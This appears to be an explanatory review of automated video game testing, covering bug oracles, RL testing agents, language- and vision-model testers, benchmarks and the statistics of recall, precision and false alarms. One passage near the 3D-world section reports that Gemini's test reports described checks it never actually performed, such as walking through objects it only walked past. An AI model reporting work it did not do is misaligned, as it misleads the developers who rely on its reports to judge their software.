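A test that doesn't need the right answer is useful for chess engines, because they evaluate positions better than the people checking them. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) tested the engines Leela Chess Zero and Stockfish with checks such as mirroring a position, which should leave its value unchanged. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that both engines violated all four checks. It also cites work on Stockfish in which such differences disappeared once the engine searched deeply enough, so a violation can come from a short search rather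 than a programming error.

*PHYFU* (Xiao, Liu and Wang, 2023) applied the idea to four physics engines. One of its rules is that two different starting states must not lead to the same final state under the same forces. This rule and a check on the gradients the engines compute flagged 5,932 of about 80,000 test inputs. Only a little over 20 inputs caused a crash, so a crash check would have missed nearly all of the errors. These are counts of inputs, and many inputs can trigger the same bug. The rule also assumes no friction. With friction, a crate that slides to a halt can end up in the same state as one that was resting there all along, so in many games the rule would report correct physics as a bug.

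### Learning what is normal

A program can also learn what usually happens in a game and report whatever doesn't fit. Wilkins (2023) takes this approach in a doctoral thesis, treating bugs as abnormal or novel events in an agent's experience. One way is to train a model to predict the agent's next observation from its current observation and action. After training on enough ordinary collisions, the model predicts that an agent pushing against a wall will stay where it is. If the agent then goes through a wall, the prediction is badly wrong and the program reports the event, even though nobody wrote a rule that walls are solid.

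Unusual events aren't always bugs. An agent's first trip through a teleporter would also produce a large error. Conversely, if many walls in the training levels had holes, the model would learn that walls are sometimes passable and wouldn't flag the next hole.

False alarms can make a bug detector useless. In *Runtime Failure Hunting for Physics Engine Based Software Systems*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 game clips, half of them showing a physics failure such as a police car hovering above a street. One video anomaly detector caught 96.8% of the failures, but only 53.7% of the clips it flagged contained one, which implies that it also flagged about 417 of the 500 normal clips. In real testing, most clips would be normal. If one clip in a hundred showed a failure, this detector would flag about 8,360 of 10,000 clips, and only about 97 of those would show a failure.

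That detector was trained on security-camera footage of crimes, so one trained on the game itself might do much better. The most accurate method in the comparison used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a vision-language model from 2024, and classified 69.2% of the clips correctly.

Sometimes the game contains a reference for how its objects should look. Luo and colleagues describe an oracle for browser games that compares the objects on the screen with the game's own image files.

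### Which bugs still need a person

Tufano and colleagues say that simple heuristics can find possible crash, stuck and balance bugs, while developers may have to define the oracle themselves for logical and user-experience bugs. Even the heuristics often depend on a number that somebody chose:

| Category | What a program can check | What a person has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | Whether the game is still running | Almost nothing |
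| Stuck | Whether the state has stopped changing | How long is too long, and whether there was a way out |
| Balance | Win rates and completion times | What range is fair |
| Logical | Whether a written rule holds | What the rules are |
| User experience | Some graphical faults | How the game should look and sound |

Categories like these come from studying real faults. For example, Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2019) based the four oracles in *Wuji* on 1,349 bugs from commercial games. A broader taxonomy can show testers which kinds of fault they aren't looking for. Butt and colleagues' taxonomy has eight top-level groups, including network, sound and navigation faults, and their review found only one testing approach that targeted sound.

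When there is no suitable rule, people have to look at the results. A map of where agents ran out of time revealed the sticking areas in the EA level. Such maps work because agents that play badly tend to stop in many different places, while a fault in the level stops many of them at the same spot. However, a difficult but fair jump can also produce a cluster, and a map of positions won't show a broken potion.

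Video shows more but takes far longer to check. At the speed of the EA setup, an hour of testing could produce 3,000 hours of video, so a program usually has to choose what reviewers watch. Tufano and colleagues' tool gives developers a list of places where the game runs slowly, with videos of each. *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (2025) describes a system that combines language-model oracles with human review.

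Reviewers also miss bugs. Li and colleagues surveyed 32 software practitioners, and 84.4% of them relied on visual inspection at least sometimes to find physics failures. They rated its effectiveness at 3.1 out of 5, and 87.5% said such failures are hard to see with the naked eye. Most had two years' experience or less, so more experienced testers might do better.

### When nobody wrote down the intent

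A reviewer who sees the behaviour clearly may still not know whether it is a bug. After Miyamoto decided to keep a glitch in *Super Mario Bros.*, a tool without access to that decision could have reported the glitch as a bug, which would have been a false alarm.

Design documents leave many such questions open. They might give the height of a jump without saying whether a player may use an explosion to jump higher. A specification detailed enough to settle every case could be as long as the game's code and contain mistakes of its own. It would also go out of date. Kato and colleagues point out that expectations change with updates, balance adjustments and the way people play, whereas self-driving cars have fixed traffic rules to follow. They suggest that developers set limits on how often a behaviour may occur and investigate when it exceeds them, taking its impact into account, though somebody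 still has to choose those limits. Speedrunners also have to decide what is acceptable, and they do so separately for each category.

But testers can do useful work without settling every case. Hardly any studio wants to keep a crash, a corrupted save file or a quest that nobody can finish, and such faults can be very expensive. Butt and colleagues cite *Cyberpunk 2077*, which was removed from the PlayStation Store because of its poor quality after seven years of development. Simple checks can also work across many games. *A Unified Framework for Mini-game Testing* (2023) reports that a tool at WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, tested 76,000 small games in 30 days and found 22,144 real bugs. The tool can hardly have relied on rules written for each of that many games.

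Exploits are harder to catch this way because the game usually keeps running normally. Developers can still write rules about results, even when they can't predict the method. If they expect a level to take at least two minutes and an agent finishes it in forty seconds, someone should look at the recording. The agent may have found a hole in a wall, or a clever jump that the designers decide to keep. The rule catches both, but it misses a hole that doesn't save time.

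## How many of the known bugs in a game do testing agents find?

In three tests with long lists of known bugs, the best agents found about 23%, 48% and 65% of them. The highest figure comes from Maniar and Banatt's role-playing game. The share of known bugs that an agent finds is its recall:

recall = known bugs found ÷ all known bugs

Testers need a list of known bugs to measure an agent's recall, which is the share of those bugs it finds. Without a list, they can count the bugs the agent found but not the ones it missed. For example, when Zheng and colleagues ran the testing agent Wuji on two commercial games from NetEase, it found three bugs that the developers hadn't known about and later confirmed. Those three could be most of the games' unknown bugs or a tiny fraction of them.

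Researchers usually get a list of known bugs either by planting bugs or by taking old ones from a game's development history and putting them back. Planting lets them choose the type and difficulty of each bug. Old bugs are mistakes that programmers really made, but somebody has already found all of them.

### Tests with planted bugs

Wuji trains a population of agents, each a neural network policy that starts with random weights. RL makes the policies better at winning, and an evolutionary algorithm keeps them varied so that they explore more of the game. Zheng and colleagues wanted both because some bugs appear only after a difficult task that a weak player can't finish, but training an agent only to win isn't the same as training it to test.

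Evolutionary methods with two goals usually compare policies on each goal separately. Suppose one policy wins 60% of its games and visits 400 states, a second wins 20% and visits 900, and a third wins 15% and visits 700. The method keeps the first two because neither beats the other on both goals, and drops the third because the second beats it on both. Wuji then checks what the policies encounter for crashes, stuck states, logical errors and balance problems, the four types listed in *Multi-Label Perceptual Bug Detection in Video Games using Deep Learning* (2026).

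Besides the two commercial games, Zheng and colleagues tested Wuji on a simple maze. *A Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Frameworks for Software Testing Tasks* reused this maze, a grid of 20 by 20 squares, with 25 planted bugs. Each bug is a position in the maze, and an agent finds it by going there. Nothing has to recognise the bug, so recall here measures exploration. If the 25 bugs were scattered at random over the 400 squares, an agent that visited 240 squares would find 15 on average.

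The comparison covered seven combinations of RL algorithm and software library, with Wuji's evolutionary part turned off. Some did better than the earlier published results, and the same algorithm could perform differently depending on the library. A difference in recall between two agents can therefore come from the implementation as well as the method.

The reward can also reveal where the planted bugs are. Before their kart-racing experiment, Tufano and colleagues marked four gateways in *Ms. Pac-Man* as places where the game would slow down, and rewarded an agent with 50 points for each one it entered. After training, the agent visited all four in 879 of 1,000 games on average. An agent trained only to play did so in 25 games, and a random agent in one. This showed that an agent can learn to keep playing while revisiting known trouble spots, but not that it would find unknown ones, because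 it was rewarded for entering these four.

None of these scores shows whether an agent missed a bug because it never reached it or because it failed to recognise it. World of Bugs, a platform built by Wilkins and Stathis in the Unity game engine, lets researchers distinguish the two. They can switch planted bugs on and off from a Python program. The agent sees the level through an ordinary camera, while a second camera draws the same view as a mask, with anything affected by a bug filled in with that bug's colour. Researchers can compare the mask with the agent's reports to find out which of the missed bugs came into view. One built-in level is a single room, where exploring is trivial, so researchers can test recognition by itself.

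The platform covers visual bugs, such as missing textures, and some logical ones, such as getting stuck. It has no sound bugs, and Wilkins and Stathis say quest and story bugs would need richer levels. Some bugs are also hard to mark in an image. If a cutscene fails to play, no particular object on the screen is wrong, so they suggest that the mask marking the bug should perhaps cover the whole view. They published labelled datasets of up to 500,000 observations but did not score any agents.

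### Old bugs from five commercial games

In *GBGallery*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2022) put 76 old bugs back into five NetEase games, including a basketball game, a tank game and a tower defence game. They then tried Wuji and four simpler tools on each game for 12 hours, repeating every run five times. DQN and A2C in the table are standard RL algorithms.

| Tool | Bugs found per run, of 76 | Recall | Game states covered |
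|---|---|---|---|
| Wuji | 17.6 | 23.2% | 49.6% |
| A2C with a curiosity reward | 17.2 | 22.6% | 51.6% |
| DQN | 14.2 | 18.7% | 44.6% |
| A2C | 12.6 | 16.6% | 41.7% |
| Random actions | 11.4 | 15.0% | 42.9% |

Wuji found on average less than half a bug more per run than the curiosity agent, which is too small a difference to show that evolution helped. An agent taking random actions found about two thirds as many bugs as Wuji.

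Together, the tools found 40 of the 76 bugs (53%) at least once, many more than any one tool found alone. In the tower defence game, only the random agent found two bugs that appear when the player has destroyed all their own towers. The RL agents were rewarded for building towers and penalised for destroying them. Other bugs involve skills that players can use only in the last 45 seconds of a match, and only RL agents survived long enough and played well enough to trigger them.

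These percentages mostly measure how well the tools reach bugs. Li and colleagues knew what caused each bug and built a check for it into the game, so the tools didn't have to recognise it. A tool that had to recognise bugs itself would probably find fewer. Crashes are the easiest bugs to recognise, but even the best tool for finding them, the curiosity agent, found only 36%.

Li and colleagues also tested whether coverage predicts how many bugs a tool finds. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Between state coverage and bugs found, τ ranged from 0.20 to 0.83 across the five games, and between the share of code statements run and bugs found, it ranged from 0.22 to 0.45. The correlation with state coverage was weakest in the tower defence game, where the random agent covered the most states but found the fewest bugs, and Wuji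 covered the fewest states but found the second most bugs.

The 76 bugs are real, but they aren't a random sample. Li and colleagues started with about 7,400 recorded issues and narrowed them down to 143, then to 76. They left out bugs that developers hadn't fixed, bugs in the payment system, and bugs that wouldn't work in their version of the game. Two of the games came without their graphical interface, so the collection includes no display bugs from them. Building the collection and the software around it took more than six person-months.

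### GBQA and its list of 124 bugs

Jiang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *GBQA*, tested language models on 30 small games with 124 known bugs. In one of them, an eight-room text adventure, the player can put together a three-part key with only two of the parts. The models send commands to the game and read its replies as text, so they don't have to interpret pictures. They play either as an ordinary player or with the game's design documents and source code. The best was Claude Opus 4.6 in thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before it acts:

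| Steps allowed per game | Found as a player | Found with documents and code |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 21 (16.9%) | 31 (25.0%) |
| 100 | 29 (23.4%) | 43 (34.7%) |
| 200 | 36 (29.0%) | 51 (41.1%) |
| 500 | 44 (35.5%) | 60 (48.4%) |

The model found almost as many bugs in 100 steps with the documents and code as it found in 500 steps without them. A description of the intended behaviour helps a tester decide what is a bug, and source code can suggest where to look.

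Most of the easy bugs that Claude Opus 4.6 found turned up within about 300 steps, but it was still finding hard ones, which require comparing events far apart in the game, when the run ended at 500 steps. A longer run would probably have scored higher. Developers have also released stronger models since Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, so 48% is not a good guide to what the best models can do now.

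The score also depends on where the list of known bugs came from. While building the games, Jiang and colleagues had an agent test each one, and their system kept adding features until the agent reported enough bugs. Three professional testers then checked 378 of these reports, accepting 124 as bugs and rejecting the rest. The testers agreed closely with each other (0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

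This means a bug is on the list only if an agent had already reported it. Suppose the games contain another 60 bugs that no agent found. If the best model missed those too, its 60 finds would be 33% of the total instead of 48%. If it found any of them, it would get no credit, because the scoring program counts only matches with the list. The list may also favour models that find the same kinds of bugs as the agent that helped to make it.

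Recall also doesn't measure false reports. A model that reported every event in the game as a bug could score 100%, so a tester can also measure precision, the share of an agent's reports that are correct. Of the 378 candidates, 33% were real bugs. Jiang and colleagues argue that missing a bug is worse than raising a false alarm, since reviewers can filter out false alarms efficiently. Whether that holds depends on how many false alarms there are. At ten minutes each, the 254 rejected reports would have taken one person 42 hours to check. Two agents with the same recall could therefore differ greatly in value to a studio.

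### Estimating how many bugs nobody found

The overlap between two testers gives a rough idea of how many bugs are missing from a list. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They mark every animal in one catch, release them, and see how many in a second catch carry a mark. With bugs, if tester A finds a bugs, tester B finds b, and m of them are the same, the estimated total is

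N ≈ a × b ÷ m

Suppose tester A finds 20 bugs, tester B finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. B found half of A's bugs. If B also found half of all the bugs in the game, the game has about 30. Together the testers found 25 different bugs, so about five are still undiscovered.

This estimate works only if B is no more likely to find a bug that A found than any other bug. In practice, some bugs are easy for everyone to find. Suppose a game has 20 easy bugs and 40 hard ones, and each tester has a 90% chance of finding any easy bug and a 10% chance of finding any hard one. Each will find about 22 bugs, 18 easy and 4 hard, and they will share about 16.6, almost all of them easy. The estimate is then 22 × 22 ÷ 16.6, or about 29 bugs, so the testers would conclude that they had found nearly all of them when the game really has 60.

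The size of the error depends on how closely the testers' abilities match. If p_A and p_B are their average chances of finding a bug, and c is the covariance between their chances across all the bugs, the estimate will be around

N × p_A·p_B ÷ (p_A·p_B + c)

The covariance c is positive when the bugs that are easy for A to find also tend to be easy for B, so the estimate falls below the true N. In the example, both averages are 0.367 and c is 0.142, so the estimate is 49% of the true N.

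The tower defence game in GBGallery shows this happening with real agents. Li and colleagues listed which tools found each of its 24 bugs. Across all runs, Wuji found eight and the curiosity agent found nine, with six in common. That gives an estimate of 12 bugs, which is half the true number and fewer than the 13 that the five tools found together.

Using two copies of the same agent makes the problem worse. In the hockey study, many of the twenty agents learned the same scoring trick. Any two of those agents would give an estimate of one exploit (1 × 1 ÷ 1), although the game had others.

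The estimate can also be too high if the testers look for different things. If A looks mainly for graphics bugs and finds 20, and B looks mainly for crashes and finds 15, they might have only one bug in common, and the estimate would be 300. But agents trained in similar ways usually miss the same bugs, so a studio using them should treat the estimate as a minimum. The studio then has good reason to keep testing if the estimate is high, but shouldn't stop just because it is low.

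### What planted bugs can show about real ones

Researchers need known bugs to find out what an agent misses. Planted bugs also help them compare agents, since every agent can face the same bugs with the same amount of playing time. A survey respondent quoted in *Towards Automated Video Game Testing* objected to research that used planted bugs: "You don't want to find the bugs you already know about". That is true for a studio. The thesis *Automated video game testing using reinforcement learning agents* reports that its agents compete with human testers at finding bugs.

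The share of planted bugs an agent finds may not predict the share of real bugs it will find, partly because the mix of bug types can differ. Suppose an agent finds 90% of missing textures and 10% of broken quests. It would find 50% of the bugs on a planted list with equal numbers of each, but only 26% in a game where four out of five bugs are broken quests and the rest are missing textures. Results for each type of bug are therefore more useful than a single total, as long as there are enough bugs of each type.

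Planted bugs can also be simpler than real ones. An agent triggers a bug in Wuji's maze by standing on the right square. One of the real bugs in the tower defence game makes the game get stuck when a monster uses a skill on a tower that the game has already removed, and none of the five tools found it. An agent could find every bug in the maze and still be unable to set up a situation like that. The five places where players get stuck in the EA test level are closer to real faults, but an agent still only has to walk into them.

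The planted bugs that an agent misses are often more informative than the ones it finds. An agent that overlooks a large hole researchers planted in the floor will probably overlook similar holes that level designers leave by accident. Finding the hole is less informative because the agent may still miss bugs that nobody thought to plant.

The list of planted bugs may be incomplete too, because the game can have other bugs. *Fuzzle*, a paper on testing ordinary software, points out that programs with injected bugs may contain unexpected ones. It therefore generates the whole program from a maze, turning the moves through the maze into a chain of function calls, so that the list of bugs is exact. This is harder to do with a commercial game that already has thousands of recorded faults. There, someone has to check reports that don't match the list before counting them as false alarms.

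Old bugs avoid some of these problems, since real programmers made them in real games, but someone has to have noticed them. GBGallery includes only bugs that NetEase's developers knew about and had fixed, so its 23% doesn't cover bugs that both testers and players had overlooked.

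## How well do language and vision models test games?

Like other testing agents, language and vision models have to reach a fault and then recognise it. Current models are much better at reaching faults than at recognising them. In 2025, a language-model agent finished 95% of its quests in two commercial games. When agents search 3D worlds by sight for planted faults, the best system so far finds 56% of them, while people find 83%.

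### How TITAN plays through a quest

TITAN, the agent that *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* describes, tests large online role-playing games. It runs on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and needs no training on the game. It works like this:

1. A program reads the game's internal state and keeps what experienced testers consider useful, such as the player's location, the current objective and nearby characters. It replaces numbers with words, so health below 20% becomes "low".
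2. Rules from expert testers and the game's own documents narrow the possible actions to about five, such as walking to the character the quest mentions. GPT-4o picks one of these or suggests another, and a script checks that the action is valid.
3. If 20 actions in a row bring no progress, GPT-4o gets a screenshot and a history of what it has tried. It has to suggest what went wrong, what to do next and whether the game has a bug.
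4. Other programs watch for crashes, stuck quests and actions that take far longer than usual. TITAN then writes a report with the evidence for a person to review.

TITAN also keeps a record of the states and actions it has tried in earlier runs, and favours ones it has tried less.

The researchers tested TITAN on ten quests in a PC game and ten in a mobile game. The bugs came from six months of the developers' records. They compared it with Wuji, with a simpler GPT-4o agent called ReAct that receives the raw game state, and with three professional testers who were new to both games.

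| Tester | Quests completed | States covered | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| TITAN | 95% | 73% | 15 |
| ReAct | 83% | 60% | 7 |
| Wuji | 82% | 55% | 9 |
| Professional testers | 100% | 34% | 5 |

The bug counts are uncertain. The paper's second count, by type of bug, also gives TITAN 15 but gives ReAct ten, Wuji seven and the professionals three. The paper reports 82% recall for TITAN, which would match finding nine of 11 bugs in the PC game, but it doesn't clearly state how many bugs the quests contained.

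The professionals finished every quest but covered few states because they took the direct route, which helps explain why they missed bugs. One quest required the player to defeat six enemies but sometimes moved on after five. A tester who defeated all six saw nothing wrong, but TITAN exposed the error because it sometimes left the fight to do something else. Another bug froze the game when the player used a certain item with the on-screen button. Wuji missed this bug because it always used the inventory menu. Both bugs were among four that were unknown before the study. However, three testers who had never worked on these games do not represent a studio's own team well.

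Removing TITAN's first step lowered the share of quests completed in the PC game from 96% to 72% and the number of bugs found from nine to six. Removing the reflection step lowered completion only to 90% and bugs to seven, although the researchers consider reflection the most important part.

TITAN now runs in eight commercial testing pipelines. Its false alarm rate is 30%, which probably means that three in ten of its reports are wrong. That is low enough for a person to check every report. But TITAN mostly reads the game's state as text, as the models in GBQA did, so its results show little about whether a model can find a fault by looking at the screen. If a villager floats beside the road and the state summary leaves out the villager's height, TITAN is unlikely to notice.

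### Finding faults in 3D worlds

*WorldAuditBench* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can find faults through a first-person camera. Its 213 tasks each contain one planted fault and are set in 13 virtual environments, including houses, a subway and a medieval village. The agent gets a description of the scene, a hint about the type of fault and an example. It can take up to 40 actions, such as moving, turning, waiting or opening a door, and then submits a report with pictures as evidence. About ten computer science PhD students did the same tasks with the same information and had up to ten minutes for each.

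GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model in the September 2026 study, found 42.3% of the faults, while people found 83.4%. Gemini 3.8 Flash found 32.4% and Claude Opus 5 found 28.2%.

GPT-6 Astra lost faults at both stages. Human reviewers who watched its recordings judged that it had exposed 68.1% of the faults, and it correctly reported 62.1% of those:

0.681 × 0.621 = 0.423

So about 32% of the faults never showed up properly in its recordings, and another 26% did but went unreported.

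The hint about the type of fault made a big difference. On the 126 tasks in Unreal Engine, Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded 33.3% of the time with the hint and the example, 31.0% with only the hint, and 15.9% with neither. Allowing 60 actions instead of 40 raised its score only to 34.9%. A studio usually doesn't know what kind of fault a level contains, so the main results are probably too optimistic for ordinary testing. Real levels can also have several faults. When Jiang and colleagues put two in a scene, Gemini found both in only three of 42 runs.

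In November 2026, *Efficient Multimodal Agents for Auditing 3D Worlds* reported better results on the same tasks. It splits reaching a fault into two steps, bringing it into view and triggering it. For example, if a lantern turns blue while nobody is looking, the agent has to see the lantern, turn away and look back before it can recognise the fault.

The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on successful runs by a much larger one, Gemini 4 Argon. They had told Gemini to follow a rule from search theory, which is to check next whichever object i has the highest value of

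pᵢ × qᵢ ÷ cᵢ

Here pᵢ is the chance that the fault is in that object, qᵢ is the chance that a check would reveal it, and cᵢ is the distance the agent must walk to make the check. Suppose a fence six metres away has a 20% chance of being faulty, and walking into it would reveal the fault 90% of the time. The value of checking it is 0.2 × 0.9 ÷ 6 = 0.03. If a chair two metres away has a 10% chance of being faulty, and a check would reveal the fault 80% of the time, its value is 0.1 × 0.8 ÷ 2 = 0.04, so the agent checks the chair first. If the chair is fine and the fence then blocks the agent as it should, the chance that the fence is faulty drops from about 20% to about 3%, and the agent moves on.

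The small model learned to explore well but not to recognise what it saw. On its own, it solved 15.7% of the tasks. The researchers therefore sent six copies into each world and had Gemini 4 Argon review their recordings. This table compares the results by type of fault:

| Type of fault | People | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon alone | Six explorers, Gemini reviewing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects at rest, such as a floating chair | 89.8% | 59.3% | 74.6% | 81.4% |
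| Contact, such as a fence that doesn't block | 81.3% | 29.3% | 43.9% | 46.3% |
| Changes with the viewpoint | 76.3% | 45.1% | 64.7% | 56.9% |
| Changes over time | 78.1% | 12.5% | 20.0% | 22.5% |
| Objects that don't suit the setting | 88.6% | 68.2% | 63.6% | 63.6% |
| All faults | 83.4% | 42.3% | 54.9% | 55.9% |

The combined system did about as well as Gemini 4 Argon working alone but cost $0.69 per task instead of $3.22. Reviewing recordings is cheaper than exploring because Gemini processes each recording once, but when it explores, it reprocesses its growing history before every action.

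Adding explorers helps less than you would expect from simple probability. One small explorer triggered 65.7% of the faults. If every fault were equally easy to trigger and the explorers were independent, six of them would trigger 1 − 0.343⁶, or 99.8%. They triggered 88.3%, so some faults must be hard for all six to trigger. Recognizing faults was the bigger problem, since Gemini correctly reported only 58% of those the explorers triggered.

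Models can also report tests they never ran. While preparing the training data, the researchers compared Gemini's reports with the game engine's logs. Some reports described walking through an object that the agent had only walked past. In one of the two engines, only 31% of Gemini's runs passed all the checks, and only 11% did for missing collision. A studio that uses such an agent should also check its reports against the logs.

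### Spotting glitches in pictures

Other tests give the model a picture or a video and measure only how well it recognizes bugs. An early one, GlitchBench (2024), had 923 images and graded the models' descriptions of what was wrong. The best model scored 57.2%.

*VideoGameQA-Bench* (Taesiri, Ghildyal and colleagues, 2025) is broader, with nine tasks and material from more than 800 games. One task asks whether each of 1,000 images contains a glitch, and GPT-4o was right 82.8% of the time. Scores on GlitchBench were much lower, but it asks models to describe the glitch, which is harder than answering yes or no. When GPT-4o had to write a bug report for each of 100 faulty images, 54% of its reports were accurate.

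The accuracy scores also need to be compared with a baseline. Gemma 3, a smaller open model, labeled nearly every image as glitched and still scored 46.7%, because almost half of the images contained a glitch.

The models had trouble with characters in unnatural poses, objects that overlap slightly, and errors that take common sense to notice, such as a character gripping a gun that isn't there. Taesiri and colleagues studied overlaps by moving objects step by step towards and then into a human figure. GPT-4.1 judged 87.8% of these images correctly but consistently failed when the overlap was slight. The models' most common false alarm was reporting overlaps that didn't exist.

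These models all date from 2025 or earlier. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, which did the 3D tasks, are newer and might score higher on the picture and video tests.

### Giving the model a correct picture

Some glitches are hard to see without knowing what the scene should look like. A robot with one arm might be a glitch or a design choice. Yu, Wiens and colleagues (2026), in *RefGlitch-Bench*, tested whether a second picture helps models spot such glitches. They recorded a shooting game with five types of planted glitch and collected 1,000 test frames, half of them faulty. They paired each test frame with a correct frame of a similar scene from the same video.

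| Model | Recall, test frame alone | Recall with correct frame | Precision, test frame alone | Precision with correct frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 34% | 64% | 88% | 87% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 61% | 98% | 70% | 58% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 28% | 76% | 88% | 72% |

GPT-5 found almost twice as many glitches with hardly any loss of precision. Gemini found nearly all of them but raised so many false alarms that its accuracy fell from 67% to 63%. It may have treated harmless differences, such as a small camera movement, as glitches. Giving GPT-5 an unrelated picture made little difference (its recall was 36%), so the improvement came from comparing the images, not just from having a second one.

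In practice, a program has to choose the correct frame itself. The best simple method was to use the most recent frame that the model judged clean. This gave GPT-5 a recall of 48%, about halfway between its recall with no second frame and its recall with one picked by a person.

A weakness of the method is that the model can mistake a faulty frame for a clean one and then use it as the standard for later frames. Yu and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 frames from real gameplay videos. Of the 551 frames that had an earlier frame to compare with, 184 were paired with a faulty one. The model wrongly flagged 84% of clean frames when the earlier frame was faulty, compared with 58% when it was clean. Across the whole set, the model caught 91% of the glitches but also flagged 71% of the clean frames.

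### Glitches that take time, and oddities that are intended

Many glitches are visible only as a change between frames. A lamp that goes out for a moment looks normal in any single frame, since lamps are often off. Models can also miss brief glitches in a video because they receive only some of its frames. In VideoGameQA-Bench, most models received one frame per second, so a flicker lasting a fifth of a second would fall between frames four times out of five.

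Models are also poor at identifying when a glitch occurs. Taesiri and colleagues made 100 videos, each 50 seconds long, and planted glitches at known times. GPT-4.1 reported a glitch in 72 of the videos but gave the right time, within five seconds, in only 19. The best model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, gave the right time in 36.

In the 3D worlds, the agent controls the camera, so it can look again at something suspicious. Changes over time were still the hardest type of fault. The six small explorers brought 87.5% of these faults into view, but their reviewer found only 22.5%. To detect one, a model has to remember what an object looked like earlier, compare that with how it looks now, and decide that nothing in the game explains the difference.

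That last step requires knowledge of the game. *Open-Ended Video Game Glitch Detection with Agentic Reasoning and Temporal Grounding* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of *Human: Fall Flat*, a game whose characters are floppy and unsteady by design. A model watching a clip reported twisted limbs and a floating character as glitches, although both were normal, and missed a crane that was falling apart. Similarly, a flying boat is a physics failure in one game but normal in another.

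The clip came from a collection of 5,238 videos of 120 games, most of which players had posted because something strange happened in them. The models had to find each glitch, describe it and give its start and end. The researchers scored the descriptions with F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

The best unmodified model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had a precision of 21.7% and a recall of 32.5%, for an F1 of 26%. The timing score is the overlap between the predicted and true intervals divided by the total time the two cover. If a glitch lasts from 22 to 29 seconds, a prediction of 20 to 29 seconds scores 7 ÷ 9, or 0.78. Claude's average was 0.47.

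Zheng and colleagues then built GLIDE, which first summarises what is happening in the game. For each suspicious event, one role argues that it is a glitch, another looks for an innocent explanation, and a third decides. GLIDE raised the average F1 of six small open models from 14.5% to 36.1%. In a test with one of those models, removing the debate lowered precision from 34.6% to 28.9%. The 26% figure is out of date as an estimate of what a single model can do, because Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from 2024 and the other unmodified models in this comparison date from 2025 or earlier.

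### Why most alarms are false when bugs are rare

Many of these tests use roughly equal numbers of faulty and clean frames, but in a real game nearly all frames are clean. If b is the share of frames that are faulty, r is the detector's recall and f is the share of clean frames it wrongly flags, then

precision = r·b ÷ (r·b + f·(1 − b))

Suppose a detector has a recall of 90% and wrongly flags 5% of clean frames. In a test where half of the frames are faulty, its precision is 95%. If only one frame in 1,000 is faulty, 100,000 frames include 100 faulty ones, and the detector catches 90 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean frames, so only 90 of its 5,085 alerts, or 1.8%, are correct. For half of its alerts to be correct, it could flag at most about one clean frame in 1,100.

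If errors were independent between frames, a detector that required two alerts in a row would catch 81% of faults that last two frames and flag 0.25% of clean pairs. If one pair in 1,000 were faulty, about a quarter of its alerts would be correct. The real improvement would be smaller, because a shadow that looks like a hole in one frame usually looks like a hole in the next.

Current models flag far more than 5% of clean frames. *Evaluating VLMs for Autonomous Agent-Driven Geometry Clipping Detection in Video Game QA* (Sony, July 2026) tested six models on 500 frames with clipping and three sets of 500 clean frames. The easy set showed the character in the open, the hard set showed the character close to walls or partly hidden, and the third set was a random sample. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, had a recall of 82%. Its precision was 87% with the easy frames, 68% with the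 random ones and 58% with the hard ones. All six models had a precision between 51% and 58% on the hard set, where guessing would give 50%.

These figures imply that Gemini flagged about 39% of the random clean frames. If one frame in 1,000 were faulty, only about one in 470 of its alerts would be correct. When the researchers gave GPT-5.5 more detail about the game and some examples, its recall fell from 74% to 26%, while its precision rose from 63% to 77%.

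*How Far Can VLMs Go for Visual Bug Detection?* (Lu, Senchenko and colleagues, 2026) reported more encouraging precision on real test footage. The study used 100 videos, totalling 41 hours and 4.3 million frames, from automated test runs of a shooting game at EA. A program picked out 19,738 frames where the picture changed noticeably, and GPT-4.1 mini judged each one. Half of the model's alerts were correct, and it judged 72% of the frames correctly overall.

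Precision was higher partly because many of the bugs were easy to recognise. In a sample of 1,000 detections, 47% were error messages that the test system had printed on the screen, which ordinary text-recognition software could have read. A second check by GPT-5 mini, which was given similar past bug reports, raised precision only to 57% and roughly doubled the cost. GPT-5 mini did worse as the first detector, with a precision of 35%.

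Lu and colleagues did not report recall, but their numbers suggest that it was low. The model flagged 2,002 frames, of which about 1,000 were false alarms. At 72% accuracy, it misjudged about 5,500 frames in total, so it would have missed about 4,500 faulty frames and caught about 1,000. This estimate is rough because the published scores are averages over videos of different lengths and the researchers describe faulty frames as rare.

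A detector with low precision can still save a lot of work. In the example with one faulty frame in 1,000, a person who spends ten seconds on each frame would need about 278 hours to check all 100,000 frames, but only 14 hours to check the 5,085 alerts, which include 90 of the 100 faulty frames. The Sony researchers recommend using models this way, as a first filter before a person or a more precise program checks the results.

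## Should a testing agent play like a person or only to win?

An agent that plays only to win can find exploits that most people would overlook, as one did with the missing collision mesh in the EA test level. But it can be a poor guide to how hard a level is for people. Suppose a level requires three jumps, each within a window of two frames, or a thirtieth of a second. An agent that reads the game's state directly might make every jump. A person who makes each jump 30% of the time would get through all three in only 2.7% of attempts.

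The agent may also report faults that any one player is unlikely to meet. This matters less in a popular game, because more players make it more likely that someone will meet a rare fault. If a fault occurs on average once in a million hours of play, and people play for two million hours in total, there is an 86% chance that at least one player will meet it.

An agent that imitates people finds the faults that players are likely to find, but it also has their blind spots. If everyone it learned from walked around a wall, it will probably do the same and never discover that the wall has no collision mesh.

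### Learning goals from human testers

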